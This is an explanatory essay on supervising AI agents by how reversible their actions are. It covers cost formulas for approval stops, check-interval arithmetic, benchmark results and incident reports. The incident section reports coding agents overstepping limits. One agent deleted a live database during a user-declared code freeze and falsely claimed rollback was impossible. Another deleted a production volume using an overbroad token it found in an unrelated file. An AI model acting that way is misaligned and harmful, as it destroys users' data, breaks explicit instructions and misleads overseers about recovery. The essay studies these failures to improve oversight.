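People and automated reviewers both miss bad actions, so it matters whether someone can undo the damage. Reviewers can often check reversible work after it is done, but they have to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it. Canale and Soulis placed their live supervisor at that point. Zhu and Cai point out that when an agent asks a person only after it has done something irreversible, "the interaction is notification rather than control".

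### Degrees of reversibility

Researchers often sort actions into classes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) has four:

- actions that change nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo;
- reversible actions, which another action cancels exactly;
- compensable actions, which have no exact reverse but which a further action can make acceptable;
- irreversible actions, for which no compensation exists or the compensation costs too much.

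Whether an action counts as reversible depends partly on how much it would cost to undo. Separating 300 wrongly merged accounts by hand might take an engineer a week. A bank would pay for that, while a small shop might apologise to its customers and leave the accounts merged.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts calls into five classes, R0 to R4. By default, its software prompts the user for permission for calls in R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the user's existing rules. A call can qualify for R1 because software saves the earlier state first, but only if the company's own system actually saves it. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action instead. A compensable action loses part of its score, depending on what the compensation can't restore, and an irreversible action scores zero. Some actions are reversible only within a bound, as an order might be until the parcel leaves the warehouse, and they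 also score zero outside that bound.

Reversibility has four parts that matter when deciding how closely to supervise an agent, and the steps of the database clean-up differ on all four.

| | Test on the copy | Live run | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of undoing | Minutes, to make a fresh copy | Hours or days, depending on what has changed since | A correction can follow, but the first email stays |
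| Time before effects spread | No limit | Until the invoicing system next bills the merged accounts | Seconds |
| Chance of noticing in time | High, because the engineer inspects the copy anyway | Moderate, because a wrong merge can look like a normal account | Almost none |
| Who else it affects | Nobody | Customers whose accounts the script merges | Everyone who receives one |

A company can be better at restoring data than at noticing mistakes in time. Suppose that 80% of the time an engineer notices a bad merge before the invoices go out, and that restoring the data then works 95% of the time. The chance of undoing the merge in time is 76%. A perfect backup would raise it only to 80%, so the company would gain more from a daily check that finds bad merges sooner.

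Reversibility also depends on the setting. If an agent uploads code to the company's private repository, the company can delete it an hour later. The same upload to a public repository may reach strangers within minutes, and deleting the original doesn't delete their copies. The two commands can be identical except for the destination. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *SABER* about resetting a database, which is routine in development and catastrophic on a live system. They tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks, some of which contained warnings that a model could find only by inspecting the project. Even the best model had a harmful violation rate above 54%, but the researchers built the tasks around hazards, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work.

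Steps that are reversible individually can be irreversible together. Deleted inactive accounts can be restored while last month's backup exists, and deleting that backup to save storage does no harm while the live database holds the same records. If an agent does both, the accounts can't be recovered, though a supervisor might reasonably have approved either step. *POLAR* deals with this by searching backwards through the whole sequence and keeping a running total of what can't be recovered.

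The order of steps can also matter. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of robot tasks, includes the mistake of taping a container shut before putting the items in, with tape that ranges from easy to peel to permanent. An agent that emails customers about a merge before anyone has checked it makes the same kind of mistake.

### When one action is worth a stop

Horvitz's rule for acting or asking can be restated in money. The decision to stop before an action depends on four quantities:

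- p, the chance that the action is wrong;
- d, the catch rate, or the chance that the check stops the action if it is wrong;
- H, the expected harm if the action is wrong and nobody stops it;
- c, the cost of stopping, including the reviewer's time and any delay.

Without a check, the expected loss is p × H. With a check, the company pays c and still suffers the harm from the mistakes that the check misses, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × H. The difference between the two is p × d × H − c. The company should therefore stop the agent when:

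p × d × H > c

Reversibility enters through H. If r is the chance of undoing the action in time, u the cost of undoing it and L the permanent loss if nobody does, then:

H = r × u + (1 − r) × L

Any assessment of an action's reversibility has to include any harm that occurs before the action is undone. *Can You Undo It?* warns that a compensable action can cause serious harm before the compensation arrives.

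Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong and a stop costs $1, roughly a minute of an engineer's time. The table shows how much harm has to be at stake before the stop is worthwhile.

| Catch rate | Smallest expected harm that justifies a $1 stop |
|---|---|
| 50% | $200 |
| 17% | About $590 |
| 5% | $2,000 |

The lower two catch rates come from Anthropic's paid testers, one from early in a session and the other from after 50 or more prompts. A prompt is less useful when the reviewer is inattentive, so fewer actions justify one. An action with $1,500 at stake still needs protection when the reviewer is tired, so the company needs a better check or a better way to undo the action.

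Suppose that undoing a bad live run costs $500 and failing to undo it costs $50,000. With a 90% chance of undoing it in time, H is $5,450, and a $1 prompt is worthwhile at all three catch rates. If the company raises that chance to 99%, H falls to $995, and the prompt is still worthwhile at a catch rate of 17% but not at 5%. Most of the expected harm comes from the cases nobody can repair, so a modest improvement in recovery can reduce it more than another prompt would.

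The same calculation can compare different checks. If a new script has a 10% chance of being wrong, and catching the mistake would avoid a loss (H) of $5,450, a $1 prompt that catches 5% of mistakes saves about $26 on average after its own cost. A careful review that costs $30 and catches half the mistakes saves about $242. The review saves more, but a company that counted only reviewers' time would choose the prompt.

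A needless prompt does further harm if it makes people less attentive to later ones. Suppose 40 more prompts follow in a session, each about an action with a 1% chance of being wrong and $1,000 at stake. If the needless prompt lowers the chance of catching an error at each later prompt by a quarter of a percentage point, the expected loss rises by 40 × 1% × 0.25% × $1,000, or $1. This raises the cost of the needless prompt from $1 to $2 and doubles the harm needed to justify it. A quarter of a point is close to the average decline per prompt among Anthropic's testers, but Yan's results suggest that the effect could be much smaller in short sessions.

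False alarms add a further cost. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of good actions, and each refusal wastes $50 of work, the average check costs almost $1 more. *RESCUE* (2026) makes a similar calculation for software that monitors robots for signs of failure. On one set of tasks, the software detected 87.9% of failures, but acting on its alarms would not have been worthwhile because it also raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful runs. That rate would have had to be 1.01% or lower.

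Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and the largest, L, is often the hardest to estimate, so the rule is more useful for ranking actions than for setting an exact threshold. The rule also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt a company, it should pay more than the rule suggests to avoid that risk.

### How often to check recoverable work

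An agent needs different supervision when the worst outcome is lost time. Suppose an agent improves a script overnight on an isolated copy, and the software saves its work so an engineer can restore the last good version. None of the agent's actions need approval, but if it makes a mistake early and nobody checks, it may spend the rest of the night building on that mistake.

Let λ be the number of errors per hour, T the number of hours between checks and c the time each check takes, also in hours. Assume that a check always finds an error and that all work after the error is useless. Checks then cost c/T hours for every hour of work. An error happens, on average, halfway between two checks, so it wastes T/2 hours, and the average waste per hour is λT/2. The total is:

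cost per hour = c/T + λT/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, meaning −c/T² + λ/2 = 0, which gives:

T = √(2c/λ)

John Young derived a rule of this form in 1974 for how often a long computation should save its state in case the computer fails. Applying it to agent supervision is only an illustration. If a check takes five minutes and an agent makes one error every 10 hours, the best interval between checks is about 1.3 hours.

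| Hours between checks | Minutes spent checking, per hour of work | Minutes of work lost, per hour of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.0 | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 24.0 | 24.6 |

If the agent makes an error once every 40 hours, the interval grows to about 2.6 hours. An agent that is four times as reliable therefore needs half as many checks, not a quarter. The exact interval matters little, since checking every two hours adds less than a minute per hour of work compared with the ideal interval.

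In the table, an hour of the engineer's time counts the same as an hour of the agent's. If the engineer's time is ten times as valuable, a five-minute check is equivalent to 50 minutes of the agent's work. With one error every 10 hours, the best interval between checks then rises to about four hours, and an engineer might reasonably check an overnight run once before bed and once in the morning.

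The assumption that every check finds the error is too optimistic. If each check has only an even chance of finding an error, the average error survives for one and a half intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval falls from 1.3 hours to about 45 minutes. This still assumes that a reviewer who misses an error is just as likely to find it at the next check. An engineer who doesn't know that families share an email address will miss the same bad merges every time.

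Errors also tend to cluster. In their paper on the safeguard *SABER* (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that agents make more errors as the text they work from grows, because they lose track of their role and rely on outdated information. Evenly spaced checks would then be too frequent early in a run and too rare near the end. A company could shorten the interval as the run gets longer, or after any check that finds a mistake.

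The formula doesn't work when an error does more than waste time. If the agent can send customers' data to an outside service, checking every 1.3 hours only limits how long the leak goes unnoticed. The company should block that action or make the agent stop before taking it, and use regular checks only for work the company can discard.

### Mistakes that change something

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon tested whether an agent's mutating actions affect its success more than its other actions do. Their agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. The researchers compared each run with a successful run of the same task and counted the extra or missing actions, with separate counts for mutating and non-mutating ones. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each extra or missing action of either kind lowered the odds of success.

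| Model and task set | Cut in odds per mutating action | Cut in odds per non-mutating action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |
| GPT-5, shop | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, shop | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shop | 92% | 9% |

The largest cuts in the odds of success were 96% for the airline and 92% for the shop, although the paper's abstract has these the other way round. Because these are cuts in odds rather than probability, an agent with a 70% chance of success would have about a 9% chance after a 96% cut and about a 65% chance after a 19% cut. Three of the six effects for non-mutating actions were small enough to be due to chance.

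Part of this pattern arises because the test judges success mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. An extra refund is almost bound to count for more than an extra search because only the refund changes the database. An agent that gives up early also makes too few changes, but the missing actions may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. The counts also give little information about the content of the actions. An agent that reads the wrong customer's record and then refunds that customer makes the expected number of changes, even though its first mistake was in the reading.

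The researchers' safeguard acts mainly at the mutating steps, which made up 14% to 18% of all steps. Before each one, a second model describes the proposed change in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The safeguard also reminds the agent of the relevant rules at that point and removes old material from its working text. The table gives success rates on a version of the tests that the researchers corrected after finding errors in the original answers.

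| Model | Airline, without safeguard | Airline, with safeguard | Shop, without safeguard | Shop, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the shop tasks. The reminders and the confirmations each raised Qwen3-Thinking's airline score by about 10 points, and together they raised it by about 20. On the shop tasks, however, using both worked slightly less well than using either alone. An agent that rereads the rules before making a change can therefore gain about as much as one that asks a person, without taking the person's time.

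A language model played the user who confirmed each change. It didn't get tired, and it had a written description of what the user wanted. The results suggest what confirmation can achieve with an attentive approver, but a busy engineer might catch far fewer mistakes.

Mutating actions are also much more common than irreversible ones. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At these rates, an agent making 200 calls would stop about 28 to 36 times if it asked before every change, but only once or twice if it asked only before irreversible actions. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different kinds of work.

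Claude classified each call separately, so it couldn't tell whether two reversible calls were irreversible together. Some of the calls may have come from simulations. Agents that make many small file edits also contribute more calls to the sample than agents that finish a job in a few steps.

The main limitation of Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible is that it measures how common those calls are, not how much harm they could do. If every call were equally likely to be wrong, and an irreversible mistake cost $5,000 while any other mistake cost $2, the irreversible calls would account for about 95% of the expected harm. Anthropic also found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, but that figure doesn't show whether the irreversible calls were among them.

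### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. But the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to his posts (Fortune, 2025).

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and said the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent could only plan.

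Lemkin recovered the data, but he nearly didn't try because the agent had told him that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. A reversible deletion is no better than a permanent one if the user believes it is permanent. After an agent makes a mistake, an engineer should therefore look up how to recover in the documentation, or test recovery, instead of relying on what the agent says.

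In April 2026 a similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and that volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

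The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. But the rule it quoted afterwards named only Git commands, so it didn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume. The agent also admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to its action, but the rule plainly didn't prevent the deletion.

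The technical limits failed too. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created it for managing web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. He says Railway offered no narrower token, while Railway says it did but concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway's system then carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

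At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup, because the newer ones seemed to have disappeared with the volume. But Railway also kept disaster backups off site, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By then the rental firms had spent a Saturday without booking records while customers arrived for their cars. Crane spent that day helping the firms rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. The cost of undoing an action, u, can therefore be high even when the company eventually gets all its data back.

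The chance of recovery depended mainly on how the agent carried out the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but the deletion took effect at once if a program sent the instruction directly. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer, who did not mention an agent, had deleted the wrong volume by the direct route (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to direct instructions.

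That delay would probably have protected PocketOS better than a permission prompt. The agent's command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. A busy engineer could easily have approved it. Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so 48 hours would have been ample.

Both companies got their data back, but others may not. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that couldn't air after an agent erased it from a production server.

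### Harm that recovery doesn't repair

A company that sorted actions only by whether it could undo them would still overlook some serious harm. *Can You Undo It?* acknowledges this and offers its classes as a supplement to limits based on severity and authority.

An agent that reads a password or a customer's records may leak them in a message, a log or a public upload. The company can change a leaked password, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's date of birth or medical history. Hu and colleagues therefore count leaks as violations, along with destructive changes to files.

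The risk of leaks is a reason not to treat "read-only" as "reversible", more than a reason to reject reversibility as a guide to supervision. Under the formula, medical records need strong protection because a leak would cause a large permanent loss and could almost never be undone. It is safest to apply that protection before the agent reads the records, because afterwards it could pass them on through any tool it has.

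Slow damage is harder to fit into the rule. Suppose a weekly clean-up wrongly replaces 0.2% of customers' phone numbers. Any single run does too little harm to justify a stop, and the company can restore last week's numbers if it notices. After a year, nearly 10% of the numbers are wrong. If the company keeps backups for only 30 days, it no longer has most of the correct numbers that were replaced. Stopping before each run wouldn't help much, since the engineer would see only a few odd changes among thousands. The company would do better to phone a random sample of customers every month and keep some older backups.

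The rule also leaves open whose losses count. The company saves money when it supervises less, but a customer may bear the harm. If a wrong merge costs the company $20 in staff time and loses the record of a customer's $900 warranty, a company that counts only its own losses will supervise too little. The car rental customers who arrived to find no booking had not agreed to let an agent work near their records, and probably didn't know that one did.

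Supporters of the rule can answer that H should include everyone's losses. That corrects the arithmetic, but the company still decides what risks other people should bear, and some harms have no agreed price. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating checks on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the user. People affected by an action can challenge it only if the company tells them about it.

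Before the company merges customers' accounts in the clean-up, it could write to them, explain what will change and give them two weeks to object. A customer is much more likely than an engineer to notice that one of the accounts belongs to the customer's brother. After the merge, the company could keep the old accounts recoverable for a month.
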